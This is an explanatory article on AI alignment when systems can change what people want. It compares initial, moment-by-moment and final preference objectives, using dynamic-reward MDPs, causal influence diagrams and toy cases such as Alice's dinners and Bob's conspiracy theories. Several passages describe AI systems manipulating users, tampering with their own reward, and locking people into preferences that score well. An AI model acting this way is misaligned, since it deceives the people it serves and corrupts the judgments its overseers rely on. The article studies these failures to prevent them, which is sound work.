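# Initial, current and final preference objectives for AI systems that can influence what people want

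## Why a system that serves preferences must be told which preferences count

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want. Designers usually turn a person's preferences into a score for the system's behavior, then train the system to maximize that score. This assumes that the preferences stay fixed while the system works. But people change their minds, and some systems can influence those changes. A recommender that picks what somebody reads every day, or a chatbot that somebody consults every evening, has many chances to affect what that person later wants. "Do what the person prefers" is then an incomplete instruction. The designer must specify whether the system should serve the preferences the person had at the start, those they hold at each moment, those they end up with, or some other set.

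### The standard objective

Researchers mostly state the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. For example, an assistant might order dinner for one person each evening. The state is everything about the situation that matters for the choice, such as the money left in the food budget and which restaurants are open. The actions are the orders the assistant could place, including none. Each evening is one time step, and each action leads to a new state, partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to each step, which here represents how the person evaluates that evening's dinner. A policy determines what the assistant does in each state. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the assistant adds up reward, so H is seven if it plans by the week.

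Suppose the person scores a good curry at 5 when it arrives on time and at 2 when it arrives late, and the curry house is late one evening in three. An order there is worth 4 on average, so a policy of ordering there all week has an expected total of 28. A dull but punctual pizzeria that scores 3 every night comes to 21. The curry policy wins. In general, the standard objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

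$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where s is the state, a is the action, t counts the steps, and the E means an average over everything that chance might do.

Adding up momentary scores is itself an assumption, and a person need not agree with the total. According to Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book on how to keep AI under human control, mathematicians first added rewards up for convenience. Someone might prefer one moment worth 40 and four worth nothing to five moments worth 10 each, although the total is lower. Russell also describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose subjects held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds in one round, and in another did the same followed by 30 seconds at 15 degrees. Most chose to repeat the longer round, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added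 more. So a sum of momentary scores can differ from the person's own later judgment, even when nobody has tried to influence either.

The most important assumption here is that a single reward function, R, applies to all H steps. The formula has no term for the state of mind of the person whose evaluations R represents.

The idea that people have fixed preferences is hard to reconcile with findings from psychology and economics, many of which Kanwal and Tran (2026) bring together in *Constructive Alignment*. People plan to wait for a reward while it is distant, then take the immediate option as the moment approaches. Hunger changes how impatient they are. After making a choice, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mainly when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. The wording of a question also affects the answer. People view a medical treatment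 more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the probabilities are identical. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that many applications of alignment methods still rely on preferences collected in a single session.

Some of this is arguably not a change in what anyone values. Russell separates preference update, where a person learns more about preferences they already had (for example, by discovering that the durian they always avoided is delicious), from preference change proper. The distinction is sound, but a learning system has trouble drawing it because it only observes what people click, choose or say. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore deliberately define a person's reward function loosely, as whatever the best available learning method would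 produce if run on that person now. They use the term cognitive state for everything in the person that affects the result, including beliefs and moods. They think a mere change of belief, or a full stomach, should generally not count as a new reward function, but they doubt that current methods can filter such things out.

### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues open with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant must choose between honouring her earlier instruction and respecting her autonomy now.

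Older cases of the same kind support different answers. Ulysses had his sailors bind him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he begged for once he heard the Sirens, and hardly anyone thinks they should have untied him. Russell pairs this with a real dilemma from bioethics: people's preferences about medical interventions and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they fall seriously ill. If the illness has not impaired their judgment, it is much less obvious that the earlier preferences should win. In both cases an earlier self conflicts with a later one, so the order in time can't settle which preferences should count. How the change came about seems to be what matters, and Alice's request for a burger doesn't show that.

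In the second version of the story, the assistant helps cause the change. Its designers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. The best policy under that objective is to ignore her first request and support her unhealthy routine. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did. At the start, she would have found this outcome horrifying and called it manipulation.

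An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of evaluator matters. The assistant plans for three evenings. Worried Alice scores a salad at 2 and a burger at −4. Relaxed Alice scores a salad at 1 and a burger at 6. Alice starts worried, but if the assistant serves a burger with soothing words on the first evening, she is relaxed from the second evening on.

| Who scores the dinners | Salad every evening | Soothing and burgers every evening |
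| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice as she was at the start | 6 | −12 |
| Alice as she is on each evening | 6 | 8 |
| Alice as she is at the end | 6 | 18 |

Each column has the same dinners in every row, so the ranking reverses only because the evaluator changes. In the bottom row, the soothing assistant even gets 6 points for the first burger, which Alice disliked when she ate it.

### Russell's warning

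The second story is an instance of a warning that Russell gave in 2019. He wrote that an intelligent machine might deliberately set out to modify human preferences "to make the preferences easier to satisfy." His example is the software that selects content on social media, which companies typically design to maximize the chance that a user clicks. Russell argues that changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict earns more clicks than showing them what they already like, and he suggests that users with extreme political views are more predictable. This can happen without malice or an explicit plan, because training strengthens whatever behaviour brings in more reward, and a user's mind is part of the environment that the system's actions can alter.

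An objective can reward changing people, as the arithmetic in the middle row of Alice's table shows. Whether social media algorithms already do this to their users is an empirical question. Russell writes as if it were established that they do, and counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions the same idea only as a hypothesis, qualified with "if true". That caution seems right for such a large claim, and the argument about incentives doesn't depend on the claim being true.

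Russell argues that it is impossible to avoid this issue by forbidding systems to change anyone's preferences, because machines alter people's experiences and experiences alter preferences. Not everybody would want such a ban, either. Carroll and colleagues observe that influence may be the main thing a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot has to offer.

Designers choose whose evaluation counts when they decide how to collect data, even if they never discuss it, because rewards have to come from somebody at some time. A click records what the user thought while scrolling, while a rating at the end of a conversation records what they think after the conversation may have changed their view.

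### Agents that alter their rewards and systems that alter people

The older of two lines of research on this problem concerns agents that interfere with their own reward function. In a real system the reward function is typically a computer program, and a capable enough agent might find a way to edit it, feed it false inputs, or influence the updates that users make to it. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering, meaning inappropriate influence by a system on the process that produces its reward. They imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which keeps its reward at the maximum. They also cite a 1954 experiment in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep. In their terms, tampering can become an instrumental goal, meaning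 something that the agent can bring about and that raises its reward.

The other line of research concerns systems that alter a person's preferences. It includes Carroll and colleagues' paper and earlier work on recommender systems by Carroll, Russell and others at Berkeley. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, the Berkeley team proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that stay closer to the natural evolution of a user's preferences.

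The problems are alike because the scorer is part of the world the system acts on. The system can raise its total score by producing outcomes that score well or by changing the scorer so that easier outcomes score well, and gains from either count equally toward the total. Everitt and colleagues make this connection, writing that if social media algorithms manipulate users' emotions to generate likes, and their intended task is to serve useful content, then they already tamper with their reward process.

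The likeness is limited because Everitt and colleagues assume a fixed intended task with an intended reward function, which lets them classify some influence as inappropriate. Nobody has that specification for Alice. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one "true reward function" at all, and argue that even if one existed, designers would probably have no way to access it. A solution from the first line of work may therefore apply to people mathematically but still leave open which changes in a person the system should respect.

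### The candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the work on reward tampering supplies another that is worth keeping separate.

- Initial-preference objective: the reward function the person had at the start scores every step.
- Current-reward-function optimization: at each step the system plans the whole future with the reward function in force now, and plans afresh if that function changes.
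- Moment-by-moment objective, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward: the reward function the person has at each step scores that step.
- Myopic objective: only the immediate step counts, and the person's reward function at that step scores it.
- Final-preference objective: the reward function the person has at the end scores every step.
- Natural-shifts objective: the reward functions the person would have had without the system score each step, weighted by their probability.
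- Constrained real-time objective: scoring is moment by moment, but the system may use only policies that leave the person's reward function to develop as it would have done anyway.
- Privileged objective: one reward function that the designer has singled out as correct scores everything.
- ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability: the system may use only policies that every reward function the person could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and among those it must pick one that no alternative improves on for some of these reward functions without making it worse for others.

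### Two meanings of "current preferences"

Two of these objectives fit the description "serve the person's current preferences", but they lead to different behavior. Here θ denotes the person's cognitive state, and each θ has its own reward function. The moment-by-moment objective scores each step by the preferences held at that step, so the system maximizes the sum of R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>, where θ<sub>t</sub> changes from step to step. Current-reward-function optimization scores all future steps by the preferences held at the step k when the system makes its plan, so the system maximizes the sum of R<sub>θ<sub>k</sub></sub>, where θ<sub>k</sub> stays the same throughout the plan. Everitt and colleagues describe current-reward-function optimization as replacing the first sum with the second.

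On Alice's first evening, an assistant that uses moment-by-moment scoring serves the burger and soothes her, because the scores of the relaxed Alice it is about to create count towards the total, which is 8 against 6 for the alternative. An assistant that plans by present preferences orders the salad, because only the worried Alice evaluates the whole plan, and she rates three burgers at −12.

Now suppose that after this first salad a friend, with no prompting from the assistant, talks Alice out of her worries. The assistant that plans by present preferences makes a new plan with relaxed Alice as the evaluator, and it orders burgers from then on. An assistant with the initial-preference objective would go on ordering salad. (All this supposes that the planner ignores the chance that its own plans will change. A planner that saw the friend coming might have a reason to keep her away.)

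The ambiguity is easy to miss in ordinary prose. Russell wants machines to implement "the current preferences of current humans" rather than those of designers who may be long dead, and either reading fits that contrast. But the difference matters to anyone who has to build or approve a system that can affect what people want. When an assistant chooses Alice's dinner tonight, for example, it could evaluate tomorrow's dinner by the preferences she has tonight or by the preferences that tonight's choice will give her.

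## Writing the model down and testing for an incentive to influence

The formula for the standard objective has no term for the person's state of mind, so a designer who wants to reason about changes in Alice must add one. Carroll and colleagues do this by extending the Markov decision process (MDP), the mathematical model behind most of reinforcement learning. To the states, actions and single reward function of the standard objective, an MDP adds a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. The extension, a dynamic-reward MDP or DR-MDP, has five parts:

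$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the outside world.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, such as worried and relaxed.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the transition function. It gives the probability of each combination of next outside state and next cognitive state.
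- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward function that belongs to cognitive state θ. There is one for every θ in $\Theta$.

The transition function covers the world and the person jointly. Soothing words from the assistant on Monday can make Alice relaxed on Tuesday, and a friend can have the same effect. Once relaxed, she may stop buying vegetables, which changes what is in the fridge on Wednesday. Everitt and colleagues use a similar model in their work on reward tampering, where the reward function can change at every step through the agent's actions or the user's updates. Their model also has a variable for the fixed, intended reward function, which a DR-MDP lacks.

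Each reward function can score any step, even one the person lives through in a different cognitive state. For example, worried Alice can score the burger that relaxed Alice will eat on Friday. But $R_\theta$ doesn't take the next cognitive state as an input, so Alice can give a low score to an evening of soothing talk but can't directly score becoming someone who no longer worries. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that letting reward functions evaluate such changes might capture autonomy better.

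The designer supplies the objective as a function $U(\xi)$, which assigns a number to each trajectory ξ, the full record of states, cognitive states and actions. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function and all the transition probabilities, which no real designer does. They argue that this makes their conclusions stronger, because a difficulty that remains under full knowledge can't be due to ignorance.

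### What the modeler has to settle

In an MDP, what happens next can depend only on the current state s and the action. A DR-MDP adds only the current cognitive state θ, so anything from the past that still matters must be included in s or θ. If Alice gets sick of burgers after three in a row, the model needs a count of recent burgers or a cognitive state for being sick of them.

Carroll and colleagues put facts about the external world into s and whatever inside the person affects evaluation into θ. This rule is clear but has odd results. People who have just eaten breakfast don't want another one, so if fullness belongs to θ, an assistant that serves breakfast has changed the person's reward function, which counts as influence under the definitions below. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to leave fullness out of θ if learning methods could filter it out. But most of these methods assume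 that people choose roughly in line with what they want, so they may even infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose.

Beliefs raise the same issue, and Kanwal and Tran give them a separate variable, $b$, so that θ represents only preferences. The variable $m$ represents how information is presented and input is requested during the interaction. At each step, the world, preferences and beliefs change together, with probabilities that depend on their current values, the system's action and $m$.

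An assistant that falsely tells Alice that burgers are healthy changes $b$ first, and may not change θ. The variable $m$ separates what the algorithm learned to do from what the designers and their institutions built around it, which matters when assigning responsibility for a change. The drawback is that the system cannot observe θ or $b$, and must infer both from the same clicks and sentences.

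Modeling beliefs separately also doesn't settle how to treat them. If a false belief makes Alice happier with burgers, an objective that uses her own scores still rewards the system for deceiving her. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring each step as the person would score it with correct beliefs. That would remove the reward for deception, but it builds a decision about what should count into the model.

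The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took the opposite approach in 1977. They held that analysts should explain behavior by changing circumstances and fixed tastes. On that view, $\Theta$ has one member and the question of whose preferences count can't arise. Carroll and colleagues share the worry about needless complexity, but think that influence is too important to leave out when AI systems interact with people. Their case seems stronger here, because an assistant that has soothed Alice gets better ratings for burgers afterwards, whether we describe the change in her as one of taste or of circumstance.

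The modeler must also choose a time step, and this choice makes a large difference to which objective a training method appears to have. Everitt and colleagues say that cutting continuous time into fine enough steps should make little difference, which is probably right for describing the environment. But when a language model learns from human ratings of its responses, its apparent objective depends on the length of a step. If one step is one token (a word or fragment of a word), the rater judges every step from the point of view they have reached by the end, which resembles the final-preference objective. If one step is a whole response, the same training optimizes only one step ahead, which resembles the myopic objective. Carroll and colleagues give both readings. A claim that a system has "a horizon of 1" is therefore incomplete without the length of a step.

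The last choice is what counts as "doing nothing". Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has a no-op action, $a_{\text{noop}}$, and define the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ as always taking it. For the dinner assistant, this could be placing no order. For a social media feed, there is no obvious candidate. Studies of whether algorithms amplify some content have most often compared them with a reverse-chronological feed, but others have used random recommendations, a different recommender, or no platform at all. The choice can change the result, because a feed that leaves its users just as a chronological feed would have may still have changed them a great deal compared with having no account. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inaction of a recommender that could also serve clickbait, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. They think designers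 should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

### Influence as a difference from doing nothing

With these choices made, the test for influence takes three definitions. The first describes how the person would develop without the system. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of the person's cognitive states. The **natural reward evolution** is the probability distribution over such sequences under the inaction policy:

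$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The second definition compares a policy with that baseline. A policy π **influences the reward** if it produces a different distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Third, an objective $U$ creates an **incentive for reward influence** if the inequality holds for every policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under $U$.

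Suppose one in ten people like Alice would stop worrying within a month without the assistant, and three in ten would with it. The assistant influences the reward, even though nobody can tell which of the three it changed. It would also influence the reward if it reduced the figure from one in ten to zero. Preventing a change alters the distribution too, so an assistant that keeps people exactly as they are is not neutral under this definition.

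The definitions cover any difference, however small, whether it is good or bad. Under them, a mathematics tutor that makes children enjoy algebra influences the reward just as a manipulator does.

The third definition requires every optimal policy to change the person, so if two policies tie for best and only one of them does, there is no incentive in this sense. Training might still produce that policy, so finding no incentive is weaker than finding no influence. As written, the sequence stops at $\theta_{H-1}$, the person's state when the last action is taken, so it misses any change that action causes. Carroll and colleagues count such changes in their one-step examples, and in practice the test needs $\theta_H$ added to the end of the sequence.

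### Tracing paths through a causal diagram

To apply this test, a designer has to know the best policies and how they affect people. A second test needs only a causal influence diagram, which shows what can affect what. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond nodes are the quantities it maximizes, usually rewards, and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

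Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks. In their diagram, one arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the system has a reason to control the opinions as a means to more clicks, which they call an instrumental control incentive.

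Their definition uses a thought experiment. Keep the decision the agent really makes, but let one variable X take the value it would have had under some other decision d. If the expected total U changes, control over X matters to the agent. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \text{observations}\,]$$

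where $U_{X_d}$ is the total with X altered in this way.

In the example of Alice's three evenings, soothing and burgers earn 8 under the moment-by-moment objective. If she still got the burgers but her mind developed as it would have with salads, she would stay worried and score each burger at −4, for a total of −12. Because the totals differ, the assistant has an incentive to control her state of mind. Under the initial-preference objective, the best plan is salad every evening, for a total of 6. If she still got the salads but her mind developed as it would have with soothing and burgers, the total would still be 6, because only the worried Alice of the first evening scores the meals.

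A theorem in *Agent Incentives* lets a designer test for an incentive without doing the arithmetic. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the objective. The recommender's diagram has such a path through the user's opinions. In the diagram for reward tampering, a path runs from the agent's first action through the next step's reward function to the reward at that step. In both cases the designer can look for an arrow to remove. Rewarding the recommender for the clicks a separate model predicts, instead of the clicks users make, would remove the arrow from opinions to reward. This only works if the model predicts what users would have clicked with their original opinions. One way to do this is to train the model on how many clicks each post would get if users saw it alone, so that its predictions don't include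 the effects of earlier posts.

If the diagram is right, the absence of a path rules out an incentive. The presence of a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one thing may depend on another, and the actual dependence could be zero. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a reward function that already assigns the maximum to every state, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with it. The diagrams also can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and they don't easily represent causal relationships that change over time. The theorem covers a single decision, so to apply it to a system that acts repeatedly, the analyst must either treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision or fix in advance how the system will make its later decisions.

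### Where the two tests disagree

The tests give different results for side effects. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an objective that rewards only entropy, meaning the unpredictability of the system's own actions, so the best policy is to choose at random. Suppose Alice's assistant has this objective and each evening does nothing, orders a salad, or orders a burger with soothing words, each with probability one third. Suppose also that Alice would stay worried without the assistant, and that one burger with soothing words relaxes her for good. The chance that she gets no burger on the first two evenings is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. She is therefore relaxed by the third evening with probability 5/9, compared with zero if the assistant always did nothing.

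By Carroll and colleagues' definition, this objective creates an incentive for reward influence, because the only optimal policy is the random one, and that policy changes how Alice develops. The diagram test finds no such incentive. Alice's state of mind doesn't affect the reward, so no arrow runs from her state of mind to the reward.

Carroll and colleagues use the word "incentive" even for influence that the system gains nothing from, which may seem strange. They do so because they care about what happens to people when optimization succeeds. Several earlier proposals tried to keep systems unaware of how they could influence people, on the assumption that accidental effects are generally less harmful than effects a system has reason to seek. Carroll and colleagues point to a simulated recommender by Farquhar and colleagues in which that assumption doesn't hold.

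The diagram test is usually the narrower of the two, but it can also detect an incentive that the other test misses. If Alice would score every dinner at −10 once relaxed, the moment-by-moment objective would give the assistant a strong reason to keep her worried, which it would do by ordering salads. Since she would have stayed worried anyway, her development matches the natural one, so under Carroll and colleagues' definition there is no incentive. The diagram test does detect one, because the total would fall from 6 to −18 if her mind developed as it would have with burgers. This incentive would matter if a friend started to talk her out of her worries, because the assistant would have a reason to interfere.

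A designer can therefore use the diagram before training to find which connection to cut, and then use the comparison with inaction to check whether cutting it was enough.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues test objectives on a deliberately tiny DR-MDP in which an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob has two possible cognitive states, natural and influenced, and starts in the natural one. The outside world has only one state. Exposure always puts Bob in the influenced state at the next step. Doing nothing always puts him in the natural state, even if he was a conspiracy theorist at the previous step.

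| Action | Bob's next state | Score from natural Bob | Score from influenced Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influence | Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The same four numbers appear in a companion example, where an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to work out. Carroll and colleagues call the two examples mathematically identical.

Each Bob gives strong ratings to steps at which he is absent. Natural Bob gives −100 to exposure even when he would be a happy conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob gives −100 to being left alone even when he would have lost all interest. The numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues argue that a learning method might plausibly produce them by asking Bob, in each state, to rate every possible step. Someone who despises conspiracy theories could well report that he especially wouldn't want exposure to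 them if he ever came to believe them.

Over three steps, the two simplest policies give these results:

| | Never influence | Always influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's state at each of the three steps | Natural, natural, natural | Natural, influenced, influenced |
| Bob's state after the last step | Natural | Influenced |
| Total if natural Bob scores every step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
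| Total if influenced Bob scores every step | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Mixed policies fall in between, because each step at which the system influences Bob instead of doing nothing lowers natural Bob's total by 110 and raises influenced Bob's by 200. The best policy is therefore "never" for natural Bob and "always" for influenced Bob, so no policy is best for both.

The natural reward evolution is equally simple, since Bob always stays natural without exposure. An objective therefore creates an influence incentive in this example exactly when every policy that is best under it exposes Bob at least once. The bottom two rows of the table are enough to check any objective that uses the same Bob's points throughout. An objective that switches between the two Bobs must add natural Bob's points to influenced Bob's, which assumes that both are on the same scale.

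### Why not put θ into the state?

A reader who knows reinforcement learning may suspect that the new model is unnecessary. An MDP state can contain anything, so it could include the person's state of mind. With a larger state $\dot{s}_t = (s_t, \theta_t)$ and a single reward function $R(\dot{s}_t, a_t, \dot{s}_{t+1})$, the standard objective would apply.

The problem appears at Bob's first exposure, a step that begins with natural Bob and ends with influenced Bob in the larger state space. The single reward function must assign this step one number, but natural Bob would assign it −100 and influenced Bob would assign it 100. The mathematics of MDPs doesn't determine which to use.

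Carroll and colleagues consider two readings of the proposal. On the first, each step should obviously be evaluated using the person's state at the beginning of that step. This adopts the moment-by-moment objective, with all its consequences, without arguing for it. On the second, the larger MDP doesn't settle which state to use, so the designer still has to choose and has lost some useful notation. A reward function written as $R_\theta$ can express what natural Bob thinks of a day that he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. A reward function that depends only on the current θ can't express that opinion, although it may be the most important one.

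The proposal is partly right, because Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can always represent an objective $U(\xi)$ once a designer has chosen it. The construction stores the entire history in the state and gives zero reward until the last step, when it gives a reward of $U(\xi)$. A policy is optimal in this MDP exactly when it is optimal under $U$ in the original model. The moment-by-moment objective only requires adding the current θ to the state. But the construction takes $U$ as its input, so it can't help anyone choose $U$.

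Merging θ into the state also weakens the diagram test. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice between one combined node and two separate ones as a trade-off between overview and detail. With one node for the whole state, the path from an assistant's action to its reward looks the same whether the assistant improved Alice's dinner or changed what she wants. Two nodes give two paths, so a designer can try to cut one and keep the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude something similar about reward tampering, which can't be identified from a standard MDP because somebody must first specify which part of the environment is the reward function.

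## Scoring everything by the preferences a person starts with

If a system can gain by changing the person who judges it, one remedy is to fix the judge in advance. Under the initial-preference objective, the designer takes the reward function that the person has at the start, $R_{\theta_0}$, and uses it to score every later step. The best policy is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H) \,\big]$$

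The subscript stays at 0 however the person's preferences change. If an assistant soothes worried Alice until she enjoys burgers, her new enjoyment adds nothing to the score, because every dinner is still scored by worried Alice's preferences. Carroll and colleagues present but reject the intuitive case for this objective, which is that changing later preferences should bring no gain if they never enter the score.

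The argument shows that the system can't raise its total by giving the person preferences that score outcomes more generously. But a person's cognitive state also affects what they do, and the results are scored by $R_{\theta_0}$, so changing that state can still raise the total. Bringing about some of the outcomes that score highly under $R_{\theta_0}$ may also change the person. The system may also have a reason to stop people from changing, even where it has no reason to change them.

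### Holding Bob in place

The objective works best when Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories, starts in the natural state. It then scores every step by the preferences he has in that state. He doesn't want to be exposed, so the system leaves him alone.

Suppose instead that Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he installed the system. Every step is then scored by influenced Bob's preferences, so the system exposes him every time. This keeps him from returning to the natural state, as he would have done after a single step without the system, and is an example of reward lock-in. Carroll and colleagues adapt the term from "value lock-in", which writers on the long-term future use for societies whose values become fixed, and apply it to one person's interactions with an AI system over time.

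If exposure occasionally failed and Bob found himself in the natural state one morning, the system would also bring him back. He would want no more exposure, but that wouldn't affect the total, because the scores would still come from his preferences on the first day, when he wanted exposure to continue.

Telling designers to begin with good preferences would work for Bob, since most people can tell which Bob they would rather trust. Good starting preferences are harder to identify for Diana, from the mathematically identical example of the AI personal trainer. If she is tired at the start, the trainer never nudges her to work out. If she is energized at the start, it nudges her at every step, even when she is tired and wants to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues classify the nudging as hard to assess, rather than desirable or undesirable. In practice, the starting preferences are often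 those the person happened to have on the day the developer collected the data.

The paper's therapy chatbot is a less contrived example. The developer learns a reward function from the current preferences of a user named Charlie, then trains the chatbot on long simulated conversations to score well on that function. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer asked him, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. People usually go to therapy because they want to change something about themselves, so it is odd to score a therapy chatbot by the preferences they start with.

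*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects more broadly that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from the transformative experiences through which values often change. Kanwal and Tran treat change in preferences as natural, and would instead limit how far and how fast a system may drive it, measured against some baseline. If the baseline is how Bob would have developed on his own, keeping his preferences fixed counts as a large shift, and the initial-preference objective has no term for that shift.

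### Why retraining may not release him

Carroll and colleagues point out that regularly measuring Bob's preferences again and retraining the system on his new answers may not help. At the next measurement, Bob is still a conspiracy theorist because the system has kept him one, and he says he wants to keep seeing conspiracy theories. The developer records that he is content and retrains the system with the same reward function as before.

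The escape can be slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each exposure has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and leaving Bob in the natural state for the next step, and that the developer measures his preferences once a month. Each measurement then has a 1 in 100 chance of finding Bob in the natural state. Once that happens, the system leaves him alone and he stays natural for good. This takes 100 measurements on average, or more than eight years, and it never happens if exposure never fails.

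Retraining works much better when the system is bad at keeping people's preferences from changing. If Alice's friend talks her out of her worries and the assistant can't talk her back into them before the next measurement, the new reward function will reflect her new view. So retraining gives the least protection against the most influential systems. This is especially worrying for personal assistants, which their owners may consult all day. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* traces lock-in to the two-way relationship between assistants and users, and warns that such systems may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable, which would reinforce the views users already hold.

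### Derek and the Writer's Curse

Lock-in is a predictable failure of an objective that never updates. Less predictably, the same objective can also drive people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example they call the Writer's Curse, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it. The model of his situation has two outside states (Derek writes poetry or he doesn't) and two cognitive states (ambitious and unhappy). He starts out ambitious and not writing.

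The initial-preference objective scores every step by ambitious Derek's preferences. He wants to be a poet, so the best policy under this objective is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as the system runs. In the example, unhappy Derek scores each further step as a poet at −10. To calculate totals, suppose ambitious Derek scores each step at 10 with encouragement towards poetry and 0 without it, and the assistant plans for ten steps.

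| Who scores the steps | Leave Derek alone | Encourage poetry at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derek as he was at the start | 0 | 100 |
| Derek as he is at each step | 0 | 10 − 90 = −80 |

The assistant scores a perfect 100 under the man's initial preferences, the only measure it uses, even though he wants it to stop during nine out of every ten steps.

The example gets worse if the −10 becomes −1,000, which changes the bottom right cell to −8,990. The top row doesn't include unhappy Derek's scores, so neither it nor the best policy changes. However miserable an outcome is, there is a version of the example in which the objective recommends a worse one. Ignoring later preferences was supposed to make this objective attractive, but it is also why nothing limits the damage here.

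This made-up example proves that such cases can exist, but not how often they arise, which is an empirical question. The total of −80 also combines scores from Derek's earlier and later preferences as if they were on the same scale. The objection doesn't depend on that total, though. Carroll and colleagues say that, whatever the weaknesses of moment-by-moment scoring, it seems wrong for an AI system to make someone constantly unhappy to satisfy a goal that no longer fits what they want.

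Derek's unhappiness is a side effect. If encouragement works equally well whether or not he is still ambitious, the assistant gains nothing from changing him, since it would still score 100 if he stayed ambitious while he wrote. A causal influence diagram would then show no path from the assistant's decision through Derek's state of mind to the reward. The comparison with inaction does reveal the problem, because every best policy makes Derek a different man from the one he would have been.

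In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the assistant can act only by changing the person. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can do nothing, or it can make him more anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three or four units.

By his original preferences, a day with one unit scores −1, for the disappointment of missing his target, and a day with two units scores 0. The way to get him to drink two is to make him aim for three, so that is the best policy under the initial-preference objective. He then drinks what he first wanted to, but he is anxious and still short of his new target, and by his new preferences the same day scores −5.

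Carroll and colleagues admit that this example is rather implausible, but it matters for the theory because it directly contradicts the original argument. They write elsewhere that the initial-preference objective removes "direct" incentives for influence, meaning those that a causal diagram would reveal. That holds if a person's later preferences matter only for scoring. But this man's target also determines how much he drinks, so the assistant's decision affects his preferences, which affect his behavior, which is then scored by his original standards. Most real assistants work with people who act for themselves, so causal paths like this should be common.

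### The cook who might come to like onions

Carroll and colleagues' most concrete example uses a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which a human and a robot share a kitchen and make soup. The human can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, which requires fetching a plate. A soup takes three onions and one plate, and is worth 25 points. The human also cares about which job they do, and the number θ, between 0 and 1, represents how much they prefer onions:

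$$R_\theta = g + \theta x + (1-\theta)\, y$$

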